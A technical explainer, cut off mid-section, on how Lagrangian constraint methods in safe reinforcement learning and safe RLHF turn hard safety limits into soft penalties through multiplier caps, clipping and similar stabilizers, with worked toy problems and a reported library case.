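# When hard safety constraints become soft penalties in machine-learning training

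## What makes a constraint hard or soft

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to improve a number, the objective. Developers can express a safety requirement as either a constraint or a penalty. A constraint requires a measured quantity to stay at or below a stated limit, even if exceeding the limit would improve the objective. A penalty is a term in the objective that worsens it as the unwanted quantity grows, so a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty. Practitioners loosely call constraints hard and penalties soft.

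A hard constraint can easily become soft in practice, because the most common way to enforce one is to penalize violations and keep adjusting the size of the penalty. Developers then add stabilizers, such as caps, clips, normalization, moving averages and schedules, to keep training steady. Some stabilizers restrict the adjustment so much that the code implements a soft penalty, even though the problem statement still contains a constraint. Training can then end with the limit violated if the violation improves the training objective enough.

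In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a reward signal. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this kind of training, uses a self-driving car to compare a fixed penalty with a constraint. The car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and trips pay well, reckless driving may be the most profitable behaviour. The designer can instead set an acceptable collision rate and let the algorithm raise the fine until the car meets it.

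### Costs, limits and feasibility

Researchers usually formalize the car's situation as a constrained Markov decision process. At each step an agent observes a state and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward and a separate number, the cost, which measures unsafe behaviour. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. J_R(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average, and J_C(π) is the total cost it runs up on average, often with later steps counting for less. The problem, as Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, is then:

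maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The cost limit d is the maximum amount of unsafe behaviour the constraint allows. A policy is feasible if it meets every stated constraint, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest reward. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this definition. In the Safety Gym tasks, the cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise, so a limit of 25 allows an average of up to 25 such steps per episode.

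The same framework applies to language models. *Safe RLHF* (2023), a method for training chat models on human judgments, uses one learned model to score how helpful a response is, which serves as the reward, and another to score how harmful it is, which serves as the cost.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object to penalties on the grounds that nobody can translate a safety specification into the correct trade-off weight, or check the translation, before running the algorithm. Too small a weight produces unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may stop the agent from learning anything. They add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which a further drop in cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. A constraint's limit can represent that point, but a penalty weight can't. They also address a standing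 complaint about constraints, that a badly designed cost function yields an unsafe agent even if training satisfies the limit perfectly. They answer that developers can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a human should carry over from one task to the next. That is a reasonable answer, but a constraint still controls only the measured cost, so safety still depends on how well the cost function is designed.

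### A toy problem

A problem with one variable is enough to show the mechanics:

minimize (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1

In this example, a number x represents the policy. The reward is −(x − 3)², the cost is x, and the cost may not exceed 1. The reward is highest at x = 3, but the constraint rules that out, so the best allowed choice is x = 1, where the reward is −4.

The Lagrangian combines objective and constraint into one expression, using a multiplier λ ≥ 0 as the weight on the cost:

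L(x, λ) = (x − 3)² + λ(x − 1)

For any fixed λ, the slope in x is 2(x − 3) + λ, which is zero at x = 3 − λ/2. This point is x = 1 when λ = 4, so the required multiplier, λ*, is 4.

The multiplier also measures how quickly the best achievable objective improves as the limit is loosened. If the limit were d instead of 1, the best achievable objective would be (d − 3)², which falls at a rate of 4 per unit of d at d = 1. Loosening the limit from 1 to 1.01 lowers the objective from 4 to 3.9601. Spoor and colleagues describe the multiplier in reinforcement learning as the slope of a curve that plots the best achievable return against cost. Where the curve is steep, tightening the limit slightly reduces the return a lot, and the required multiplier is large.

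### Why a free multiplier enforces the limit

For the constrained Markov decision process, the Lagrangian is J_R − λ(J_C − d). Training looks for the policy that maximizes this expression when λ is chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds the limit d by 0.1, a multiplier of 10 subtracts 1 from its reward, and a multiplier of 1,000 subtracts 100. Because λ has no upper bound, the penalty can exceed any reward. For a feasible policy, λ(J_C − d) is zero or negative, so subtracting it never lowers the value below the policy's reward. The solution is therefore the feasible policy with the highest reward. This argument depends on λ being able to take any non-negative value.

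A Lagrangian method turns this into an algorithm by alternating two steps. One improves the policy on reward minus λ times cost, and the other updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. While the policy violates the limit, λ rises, and once cost drops below the limit λ falls again, never going under zero. On the toy problem, starting from λ = 0 with η = 1 and solving for x exactly each time, the run goes like this:

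| Update | λ | x | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The distance from λ to 4 halves at every update, and x closes in on 1.

The process cannot settle at a point that violates the limit, because any remaining excess raises the multiplier λ again. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) states more generally that at any fixed point of the average update, the cost J_C is at most the limit d, and λ is positive only if J_C = d. It also bounds the violation during training. Each update adds at least η times the current excess to λ, so after K updates the average excess is at most (λ_K − λ_0)/(ηK). If λ grows more slowly than K, the long-run average cost meets the limit. In the toy run, the excesses 2, 1, 0.5 and so on add up to 4, which is λ*/η, so the average excess is about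 0.4 over ten updates and about 0.04 over a hundred.

This guarantee applies to the policy at the end of training. The toy run starts at x = 3, the most unsafe point the problem allows, and a real agent would have acted on that policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates algorithms that aim for safety after convergence from those that also aim for it during training. Most methods that limit total cost are in the first group.

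Real runs are also noisier. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with this update on four navigation tasks, with ten runs per setting, and averaged the cost over the final 5 percent of training. With a limit of 10, the mean costs were between 7.8 and 9.6. With a limit of 25, three of the four tasks ended slightly above it, the highest at 26.7. So the multiplier brings the cost close to the limit, and a small overshoot after finite training does not by itself show that anyone has weakened the constraint.

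### Three formulations of the same requirement

Suppose a developer skips the multiplier update and fixes a weight c on the cost, minimizing (x − 3)² + cx. The minimum is at x = 3 − c/2. A weight of 4 gives x = 1, which is exactly the limit. A weight of 3 gives x = 1.5, which violates it, and a weight of 6 gives x = 0, which is safer than required but raises the objective (x − 3)² from 4 to 9. Because the limit does not appear in the expression being minimized, relaxing it to 2 would not change the trained x unless someone also changed c.

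A penalty on the violation alone behaves differently. Minimizing (x − 3)² + w·max(0, x − 1) charges nothing below the limit and w per unit above it. Any w of 4 or more gives x = 1, so the developer does not have to guess the required multiplier, only to exceed it. This is an exact penalty: a penalty on the amount of violation with a weight large enough that its minimizer meets the constraint. (Squaring the violation loses this property. With a term w(x − 1)² the answer is x = 1 + 2/(1 + w), always a little over the limit: 1.02 for a weight of 99.)

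All three approaches can produce x = 1, so the result of one training run does not tell them apart. They separate when the reward changes scale. Multiply the reward by 10, so that the objective becomes 10(x − 3)²:

| Formulation | Result at the original scale | Result with 10 times the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weighted sum, weight 4 | x = 1 | x = 2.8 |
| Fixed penalty on the violation, weight 5 | x = 1 | x = 2.75 |
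| Constraint with a free multiplier | x = 1, λ = 4 | x = 1, λ = 40 |

The violation penalty with weight 5 enforces the constraint until the reward has grown by a factor of 1.25, when the required multiplier reaches 5. Beyond that, the excess depends on the reward just as it does under the weighted sum.

From here on, "softening" means changing a method so that the amount of violation at the end of training depends on how much reward the violation earns. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant should not change whether training meets a true constraint. Rescaling only changes the reward's units, so it preserves the ranking of policies by reward. The condition J_C ≤ d doesn't involve reward, so the solution of the constrained problem stays the same. If the final violation changes when the reward is rescaled, the method was trading violation for reward.

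With ten times the reward and the same η, the toy multiplier has to rise to 40, and each update closes only 5 percent of the remaining gap instead of half. Someone who stopped both runs after ten updates would see a large violation in the rescaled one and might wrongly conclude that the constraint was soft. Running longer avoids this mistake by giving the multiplier time to settle. Increasing η by the same factor as the reward also avoids it, and reproduces the original path of x exactly.

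### Two meanings of "hard"

The criterion tests only how firmly training enforces a limit. The word "hard" also covers what the limit applies to, which may be every output or state, all but a small fraction of them, or only their average.

Wachi and colleagues catalogue seven formulations of safety constraints. The mildest limit the expected total cost or the expected number of visits to unsafe states. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any unsafe state. The strictest require cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability 1. They write that formulations using an expectation concern the "averaged" performance of safety, and that those that must hold with probability 1 usually provide more safety but less reward.

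A constraint on the average can be much weaker than a guarantee for each output. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give a two-prompt example in which a response counts as unsafe if its cost exceeds 0. A language model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and the other at a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model satisfies an average limit of 0 even though half of its answers are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation", and they also produced it in training. They started with a model whose average cost was already under the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe, and trained it further under the average constraint. Its safety did not improve, because the multiplier λ does not rise while J_C is below d. When they replaced each cost C with max(C, 0), so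 that very safe responses could no longer offset unsafe ones, the number of unsafe responses fell.

*Safe RLHF* first requires all responses to be harmless, then acknowledges that this is difficult to guarantee and restates the constraint as an expectation, so it applies only to the average. Later methods have tried to recover some of the lost strictness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists one that uses a high-confidence guarantee instead and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs.

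An average limit can be stronger than this. If the cost counts unsafe steps, and the average count per episode is at most 0.05, then at most 5 percent of episodes can contain an unsafe step. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this principle to define a cost. For an episode of T + 1 steps and a tolerated failure probability δ, each unsafe state has a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe state has a cost of −δ/(T + 1). Keeping the expected undiscounted total at or below zero then ensures that the probability of an episode containing an unsafe state is at most δ. The converse does not hold, so the average limit is stricter than it needs to be. The negative cost is much smaller here than in the language-model example, with its −10 and 5, so a whole episode of safe states can offset only δ of one unsafe state.

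The literature uses "hard" and "soft" to describe both what a limit covers and how it is enforced, sometimes in a single definition. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) bases the distinction on what the limit covers, calling a limit on the number of crashes per run soft and a ban on crashing into pedestrians hard. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) bases it on enforcement, and classifies Lagrangian methods as soft because they penalize violations but still allow them. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) defines three levels: satisfaction guaranteed at every step, satisfaction with a stated probability, and satisfaction that is "encouraged". The lowest level includes both penalties on violations and limits on expected cost, although an optimizer can accept an ordinary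 penalty in exchange for more reward but cannot make that trade when a limit on the average is properly enforced.

How firmly a limit is enforced is separate from what it covers, so a method can be strong on one and weak on the other. A Lagrangian method with a free multiplier firmly enforces an average limit and passes the scaling criterion, but it may still leave many individual outputs unsafe. A fixed penalty on each unsafe response covers every response but enforces no limit firmly. The rectified cost of Peng and colleagues widens what the limit covers, and they prove that their formulation is equivalent to a constraint on every response, but this equivalence also depends on a multiplier that can take any positive value.

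### When a fixed penalty is the better choice

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien argue in *Position* (2025, last revised October 2026) that penalties are suitable for preferences, while non-negotiable requirements call for constraints. They criticize training on a fixed weighted sum of the loss and penalties, but explicitly exempt classical methods that penalize only the violation of a constraint.

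Part of their case is mathematical. In a convex problem such as the toy one, the right fixed weight recovers the constrained solution, but finding that weight amounts to solving the constrained problem. In non-convex problems, which include most of deep learning, they show with a small trigonometric example that such a weight may not exist. Searching for a weight can also require more training. To train a network with half of its parameters set to zero, the search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. In a classification task that required an average prediction of at least 70 percent for one class, none of the weights they tried hit the target, while the Lagrangian method hit it with step sizes that differed by orders of magnitude.

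Their remaining argument concerns accountability and does not depend on convexity or compute. A stated limit is a claim about the trained model that can turn out to be false. Raising that limit visibly relaxes the requirement, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes it just as much but looks like hyperparameter tuning. Their example is a language model that is required to produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness.

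Advocates of constrained methods concede several points to those who prefer penalties. Fixed penalties work in standard training pipelines, and moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. For a regularizer, or any other quantity without a clear threshold, a strict limit would misdescribe the problem. Constrained problems can also be harder to solve, with more delicate dynamics and more settings to choose, and a model that meets its limit on training data may exceed it on new data. The advocates reply that this last objection applies equally to penalties, and that difficulty is a reason to build better constrained methods rather than to solve a different problem.

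The reply holds for genuine requirements, but the difficulty it sets aside is what leads developers to add stabilizers. Ramirez and colleagues observe that a fixed penalty is a Lagrangian method with its multiplier step size set to zero. Many methods fall between that and a multiplier free to reach any value. Their multipliers move, but only within bounds or for part of training. These methods keep d in the problem statement, so a reader can check the model against that level. But the setting that determines whether training reaches it may be a line in a configuration file, which a developer can change as quietly as a penalty weight.

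## Check the cap on the multiplier

The simplest stabilizer to look for is an upper bound on the multiplier. Developers add one to stop λ from growing too large, and it takes one extra operation in the update:

λ ← min(Λ, max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)))

The cap, Λ, is the largest value the multiplier can take. In code it may appear as a clamp, a clip, a minimum or a projection onto an interval. The multiplier class in OmniSafe (2022), a library of safe reinforcement-learning algorithms, clamps λ between 0 and the setting `lagrangian_upper_bound` after every update. A comment on that line gives the range as zero to infinity, which is true only if no upper bound is set. An auditor therefore needs the configured value as well as the code.

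### What a cap does to the constraint

Let f(x) be the objective to minimize and g(x) the cost minus the limit, so that the constraint is g(x) ≤ 0. The Lagrangian adds λg(x) to the objective, and the multiplier moves in whichever direction makes that term larger. For a given x, λg(x) is a straight line in λ, so its maximum over the range from 0 to Λ lies at one end. If g(x) is positive, the maximum is at λ = Λ and equals Λg(x). If g(x) is negative, the maximum is at λ = 0 and equals 0. If g(x) is zero, the term is 0 for every λ. One expression covers all three cases:

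max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ Λ of λg(x) = Λ · max(0, g(x))

Without a cap, the charge for a violation has no upper limit. With a cap, a violation costs Λ per unit of excess, and the problem becomes:

minimize f(x) + Λ · max(0, g(x))

Capping the multiplier at Λ replaces the constraint with a fixed penalty of weight Λ on the violation, and the limit holds only if Λ is large enough.

In the toy problem, which minimizes (x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, the required multiplier λ* is 4. With a cap of Λ = 5, the solution is still x = 1. With Λ = 2, the slope 2(x − 3) + 2 is zero at x = 2, which violates the constraint by 1. Doubling the objective to 2(x − 3)² raises the required multiplier to 8, so Λ = 5 is now too low and the solution moves to x = 1.75.

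| Cap Λ | Result for (x − 3)² | Result for 2(x − 3)² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | x = 2 | x = 2.5 |
| 5 | x = 1 | x = 1.75 |
| 10 | x = 1 | x = 1 |

The same cap can therefore enforce a limit in one project and fail in another that pays larger rewards.

With Λ = 2 and a step size of 1, the toy run gets stuck after one update. The multiplier goes from 0 to 2, and x falls from 3 to 2. Each later update would raise λ to 3, but the cap returns it to 2. This state, with the multiplier at its cap and the constraint still violated, is called saturation. Training now minimizes (x − 3)² + 2(x − 1), a weighted sum with a fixed weight, so tightening the limit from 1 to 0.5 would leave x at 2.

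In a training log, a saturated multiplier is easy to mistake for a converged one, because both have stopped moving. The cost curve distinguishes them. If λ stays at the cap Λ while the cost stays above the limit d, the run is saturated. If λ settles below Λ with the cost near d, the cap did not affect where that run ended, although it might in another run with larger rewards or a tighter limit. If λ reaches the cap and later falls below it, the cap slowed the correction but may not have changed the result.

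### How large the cap has to be

Optimization theorists worked out the condition on Λ, known as exact penalties, long before safe reinforcement learning adopted it. In *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) give a short proof for convex problems in which at least one point strictly satisfies the constraint. They show that the penalized and constrained problems have exactly the same solutions if the penalty weight is greater than λ*.

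The proof compares any point x that violates the constraint with the constrained solution x*. The penalized value of x is f(x) + Λg(x). Since Λ is greater than λ* and g(x) is positive, this value is greater than f(x) + λ*g(x), the Lagrangian at the required multiplier. In a convex problem, x* minimizes that Lagrangian, and the minimum value is f(x*). So every violating point scores worse than x* and cannot be the optimum.

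The toy problem shows the same thing when we compare the gain from a violation with its penalty. Moving from x = 1 to some larger x lowers the objective by 4 − (x − 3)², which factors into (5 − x)(x − 1). Dividing by the excess, x − 1, gives a gain of 5 − x per unit of violation. That gain is always below 4 and approaches 4 as x approaches 1, so a penalty of 4 per unit always exceeds it.

The penalty weight should be strictly greater than λ*. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which brought exact penalties to this kind of training, states its theorem for weights greater than or equal to λ*, but equality can fail. Suppose the task is to maximize x between 0 and 2 subject to x ≤ 1. Here λ* is 1. With a weight of exactly 1, every point from 1 to 2 scores the same, so the optimizer may stop at a point that violates the constraint.

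With several constraints, the condition depends on how the penalty combines the violations. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds them up with a common weight, which must be at least as large as the largest required multiplier. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) penalizes only the largest violation, so the weight has to exceed the sum of the required multipliers. If a method caps each multiplier separately, each cap has to exceed the multiplier its own constraint requires.

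All of this depends on the sharp corner in max(0, g(x)), and squaring the violation removes that corner. *CSPO* (2026) notes that even penalties with such a corner are exact at a finite weight only under additional conditions. Of these, convexity is the most likely to fail when the model is a neural network.

### Non-convex problems can need a larger cap

In the trigonometric example, Ramirez and colleagues minimize cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6 (about 0.52), where the objective is 0.866. The required multiplier is ε/√(1 − ε²), about 0.58.

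A cap of 1 fails here, although any cap above 0.58 would be enough in a convex problem. At x = π/6 there is no violation, so the penalized objective is the same as the original objective, 0.866. At x = π/2 the original objective is 0 and the excess is 0.5, so the penalized objective is 0.5. The minimizer is therefore π/2, which has the largest violation the problem allows.

Finding a cap that works requires comparing π/6 with every violating point. Beyond π/6, the function cos x + Λ(sin x − 0.5) is concave, so its lowest value is at either π/6 or π/2. The value at π/2 is 0.5Λ, which reaches 0.866, the value at π/6, when Λ is about 1.73, three times the required multiplier.

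The two numbers differ because λ* measures the gain per unit of violation for a very small violation, while the cap has to exceed the best gain per unit from a violation of any size. In a convex problem the gain per unit is highest for the smallest violations, so the two numbers coincide, but in the cosine problem it is highest for the largest violation. The gap widens as the limit tightens. At ε = 0.1, λ* is about 0.10, but the cap has to be at least 1.11. A developer who estimated λ* from small changes in the limit and set the cap at five times that estimate would still set it too low.

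The exactness proof in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* relies on the constrained solution minimizing the Lagrangian. That fails in the cosine problem, where, with λ set to 0.58, the Lagrangian is 0.866 at the constrained solution, π/6, but only 0.29 at π/2. For a neural-network policy, it is an assumption that the constrained solution minimizes the Lagrangian, so the resulting threshold is only a guide.

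Real training also follows the slope from wherever the model starts instead of searching the whole range, which can help or hurt. With a cap of 1, π/6 is still a local minimum of the penalized objective, and a run that starts anywhere below π/4 ends there, while a run that starts above π/4 ends at π/2. Raising the cap to 1.8 makes π/6 the best point overall, but a run that starts above about 1.06 still ends at π/2. Two teams could therefore use the same capped method on the same problem from different starting points and reach opposite conclusions about whether the constraint holds.

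Reinforcement learning with a limit on average cost is less vulnerable to this than it seems, because a policy can randomize. In the cosine problem, randomizing makes the problem convex. If the learner chooses x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half, its average cost is 0.5, which meets the limit, and its average objective is 0.5, which is better than 0.866. Loosening the limit by 0.01 lets it choose π/2 one percentage point more often, which lowers the average objective by 0.01. The required multiplier is therefore 1, and any cap above 1 works.

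The same thing happens in a constrained Markov decision process. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* notes that reward and cost are linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action, even though they are not convex in the policy's parameters. The convex theorems therefore apply when the learner can represent every policy and optimize over all of them. A neural network trained by gradient steps satisfies neither condition exactly, so it is prudent to set the cap well above λ*.

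### Bounding the required multiplier

Nobody knows λ* before training. Spoor and colleagues trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 on eight safety tasks, and found that the best value depended heavily on the task. Within a task, the slope of the curve relating return to cost also changed with the cost limit. A cap that is high enough at a cost limit of 25 may therefore be too low at a limit of 10, and a cap's success on one benchmark is weak evidence that it will work on another.

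A developer can still put an upper bound on λ* without finding it. The method needs one strictly feasible solution, meaning a point x̄ that meets the constraint with some slack. In a convex problem, the lowest value of the Lagrangian at λ* is the best feasible objective, f(x*). The value at x̄ can't be lower than that, so:

f(x*) ≤ f(x̄) + λ*g(x̄)

Since g(x̄) is negative, rearranging gives:

λ* ≤ (f(x̄) − f(x*)) / (−g(x̄))

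The numerator is how much worse the safe point performs than the best feasible point, and the denominator is the safe point's slack. In the toy problem, the safe point x̄ = 0 has an objective of 9, against a best feasible value of 4, and a slack of 1. The bound is (9 − 4)/1 = 5, so a cap above 5 is certain to preserve the constraint, although the true requirement is 4.

This version uses f(x*), which the developer doesn't know either. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* and *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) both allow a lower bound on f(x*) in its place, though the resulting cap is looser. The toy objective is a square, so 0 is a lower bound, and x̄ = 0 then gives a cap of 9/1 = 9. The choice of safe point matters more with this lower bound. A point close to the limit, x̄ = 0.5, has a better objective, but its slack is so small that the cap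 rises to 12.5. A more cautious point, x̄ = −1, gives 16/2 = 8.

*Towards Painless Policy Optimization for Constrained MDPs* (2022) contains a version for reinforcement learning that a developer can compute. Let γ be the discount factor, which makes later steps count for less. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), so no safe policy can fall short of the best one by more than that. Let ζ be the largest slack any policy can achieve. Then:

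λ* ≤ 1 / (ζ(1 − γ))

Finding ζ takes one ordinary training run that optimizes only for safety. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of ζ = 5, measured in discounted cost, the bound is 100/5 = 20. The proof sets the cap at twice the bound, or 40. A developer who later multiplies the rewards by 10 has to multiply the bound and the cap by 10 too.

Caps on the multiplier are common in theoretical work and do no harm there. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) keeps each multiplier between 0 and a value U, and explicitly assumes that U exceeds the largest required multiplier. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* sets its cap by adding a positive margin to an upper bound on λ*. Theorists use a cap because their error bounds grow with the multiplier and would be useless if it were unlimited. They add the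 margin because an imperfectly trained policy can exceed the constraint limit by more when the cap is barely above λ*. A paper can therefore have both a capped update and a valid guarantee, as long as the cap in the code satisfies the proof's assumption.

The bound is undefined when no solution has any slack, because its denominator is then zero. This always happens when a cost that can never be negative has a limit of zero, which is how many people would naturally write "no unsafe behaviour at all". In some of these problems no finite cap is enough. For example, if the toy objective has the constraint (x − 1)² ≤ 0, only x = 1 satisfies it. A small violation there adds almost nothing to the squared cost, while the objective still improves at a rate of 4, so the minimizer lies above 1 for every finite Λ. A finite cap is enough in problems with finitely many states and actions, because reward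 and cost are both linear in the visit frequencies, but the formula still doesn't give its size.

### Caps chosen by experience

Practical methods often don't check the bound. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes a method that invokes the exact-penalty theorem and then fixes the weight at 5, on the grounds that 5 worked across tasks and that the largest multiplier is intractable to estimate. That may be a sensible engineering choice, but it leaves the theorem's only numerical condition unchecked, so the evidence that the constraint holds is the measured cost on the six tasks tested.

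Milosevic and colleagues used a penalty weight of 30 and a cost limit of 25 on eight simulated robot tasks. The final cost was under the limit on six tasks, but reached 37.9 and 53.4 on the other two. These results alone aren't enough to tell whether the weight was too small, because estimation error and unfinished training can also leave the cost too high, and several of the competing methods exceeded the limit on the same two tasks. Repeating the runs with a larger weight would help distinguish these explanations.

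An auditor also has to check which number the code caps. Augmented Lagrangian methods use both a multiplier and a penalty factor ρ, which sets how strongly the method reacts to the current violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps ρ and cites exact-penalty theory in support. In this method, each update adds ρ times the violation to the multiplier. If the multiplier has no upper bound, it keeps rising while the violation lasts, and a cap on ρ only limits how fast it rises, so the constraint can remain hard. Capping both numbers would bring back the problem of choosing a high enough value.

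*Exact Penalty Method for Variationally Coherent Stochastic Programming Problems* (2026) divides exact-penalty algorithms into those that start with a large enough weight and those that adjust the weight while they run. A method with a low fixed cap does neither, because its designer doesn't know that the weight is large enough and its code can't raise the weight above the cap if it's too small.

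### A reported case: CUP with a cap of 0.2

In *Issues about cup*, GoodEureka, a user of the Safe-Policy-Optimization library (SafePO), reported a run in which the multiplier saturated. The run used an algorithm called CUP on a simulated navigation task, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. The library capped the multiplier at 0.2, and the multiplier reached that value very quickly. The cost did not come down effectively. The user thought the method had degraded into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that maximizes reward and has no cost term.

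*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduces CUP, short for constrained update projection, which updates the policy in two stages. The first stage improves the policy on reward and may break the cost limit. The second looks for the closest policy that satisfies the limit, measured by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The multiplier is used in the second stage, and the published update keeps it from going below zero but sets no upper bound. The paper reports average final costs just under the limit on all five simulated robot tasks, for example 23.3 against a limit of 24.5. Those tasks were different from GoodEureka's, so the contrast is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the cap.

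Comparing the value of 0.2 with the much larger multipliers in other methods is misleading. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* page documents the library's ordinary approach, which trains on the reward signal minus λ times the cost signal, all divided by 1 + λ. In that approach, a multiplier of 0.2 means that cost counts one-fifth as much as reward.

CUP's second stage doesn't use the reward signal. The version in OmniSafe (2023), a sister library, minimizes the cost signal times λ times a constant, plus the KL divergence from the policy that the first stage produced. The constant is (1 − γν)/(1 − γ), where ν is a smoothing parameter. It equals 5.95 with γ = 0.99, as in GoodEureka's run, and ν = 0.95, the value SafePO lists for its Lagrangian methods. A multiplier of 0.2 therefore gives cost a weight of 1.19 relative to the KL divergence, rather than relative to reward.

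For small policy changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change while the cost term changes in proportion to it, so the distance the second stage moves the policy is roughly proportional to λ. A cap on λ therefore limits how far each correction can go. If the reward stage moves the policy back by more than that every time, the cost stays above the limit. Whether 0.2 is too low depends on the relative size of these two movements, which can't be determined by comparing λ with another algorithm's multiplier.

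The cap may not have been the main cause. GoodEureka also reported that a check on the KL divergence usually stopped the second stage after a single update. In OmniSafe's code, that check measures how far the policy has moved since the second stage began and stops the stage once the distance passes a target. If SafePO's code works the same way, the second stage was already moving the policy as far as the check allowed, and raising the cap alone might have changed little. Separating the effects of the cap and the check would take one run with a higher cap and another with the check switched off. GoodEureka reported only one run with one random seed, and asked whether the behaviour was expected or the result of a wrong setting. The report shows a plausible way for a cap to weaken a constraint, but it doesn't show that CUP fails in general.

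### The case for caps

Developers have good reasons to limit the multiplier. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) identifies overshooting and oscillation as common problems in Lagrangian training that lead to poor policies and unstable learning. The multiplier accumulates past violations, so it can rise far above λ* while a slow-learning policy adapts.

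In the toy problem, a cap can prevent most of this overshoot. Suppose x stays at 3 for the first ten updates because the model hasn't yet learned to respond. The excess is 2 each time, so λ reaches 20. When the model does respond, x drops to −7 and the objective jumps to 100, compared with 4 at the solution. It then takes several more updates to recover, through x = −3, −1 and 0. With a cap of 5 on λ, x drops only to 0.5 and the objective reaches only 6.25. Both runs end at x = 1. The capped run can still meet the constraint because the cap is above λ*.

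The argument for a cap is strongest when no feasible solution exists. Suppose the toy task makes any x below 2 impossible while the limit stays at 1. The excess is then at least 1 at every update, so an uncapped multiplier grows indefinitely. In SafePO's ordinary Lagrangian update, which divides by 1 + λ, the reward signal's weight falls to one-thousandth when λ reaches 999. Random error in the cost estimates can then outweigh the reward, even for choices that don't affect safety. *CSPO* notes that large penalty weights amplify the variance of the training signal and can make a policy overly conservative. A cap keeps enough weight on the reward for it to influence training, and yields a usable policy.

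*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, an uncapped multiplier stays bounded, so some methods may not need a cap. Above a certain threshold, the multiplier puts enough pressure on cost that each policy update lowers the cost whenever the policy is violating the limit or close to it. Late in training, the amount by which the multiplier can exceed this threshold before the constraint is met shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the policy responds to this pressure, which an infeasible problem rules out.

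A cap also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible violation when the limit can't be met. In the infeasible toy problem, a cap of 5 gives x = 2, which violates the limit by 1, the minimum possible. With the objective multiplied by 10, the same cap gives x = 2.75, a violation of 1.75. The model again accepts the extra violation in exchange for more reward.

A cap also makes it harder to notice an unattainable limit. An uncapped multiplier that keeps rising is a sign that the limit may be unattainable, but a multiplier that stays at its cap could also mean that the cap is too low. Training a policy to minimize cost alone helps distinguish the two cases. If the policy's final cost is below the limit, the problem is feasible, and the policy's slack is the denominator in the bound on λ*. If its final cost is above the limit, the limit is probably too strict for the task, though training may instead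 have failed to find a feasible policy.

If Λ exceeds a bound on λ* whose assumptions hold, developers can accurately describe the method as constrained and give the bound along with the cap. Otherwise, they should describe it as a penalty of Λ units of reward per unit of cost above d, and report the final cost and whether the multiplier finished at its cap. For the toy run with Λ = 2, they would report "limit 1, final cost 2, multiplier saturated at 2".

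## Check the clipping, normalization and update rules

A program can limit the multiplier's influence without an explicit cap. Several operations turn the cost of an unsafe action into a change in the policy, and developers add stabilizers to most of them. FSRL, an open-source library for safe reinforcement learning, follows a typical order. It first compares the measured cost with the limit and adjusts λ. It then estimates how much each action contributed to reward and to cost, normalizes both estimates, limits how far the reward term can move the policy, and adds the reward and cost terms together. Finally, it computes the gradient, which is the direction and size of the parameter change, and may clip it.

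Some stabilizers change the solution that training settles on, some change only how long training takes to reach it, and others lower the effective cap, which is the largest weight the program can put on cost relative to reward.

### Clipped costs

Rare, severe costs make training noisy, so a developer may clip each episode's cost C at a bound B. The constraint then becomes:

average of min(C, B) ≤ d

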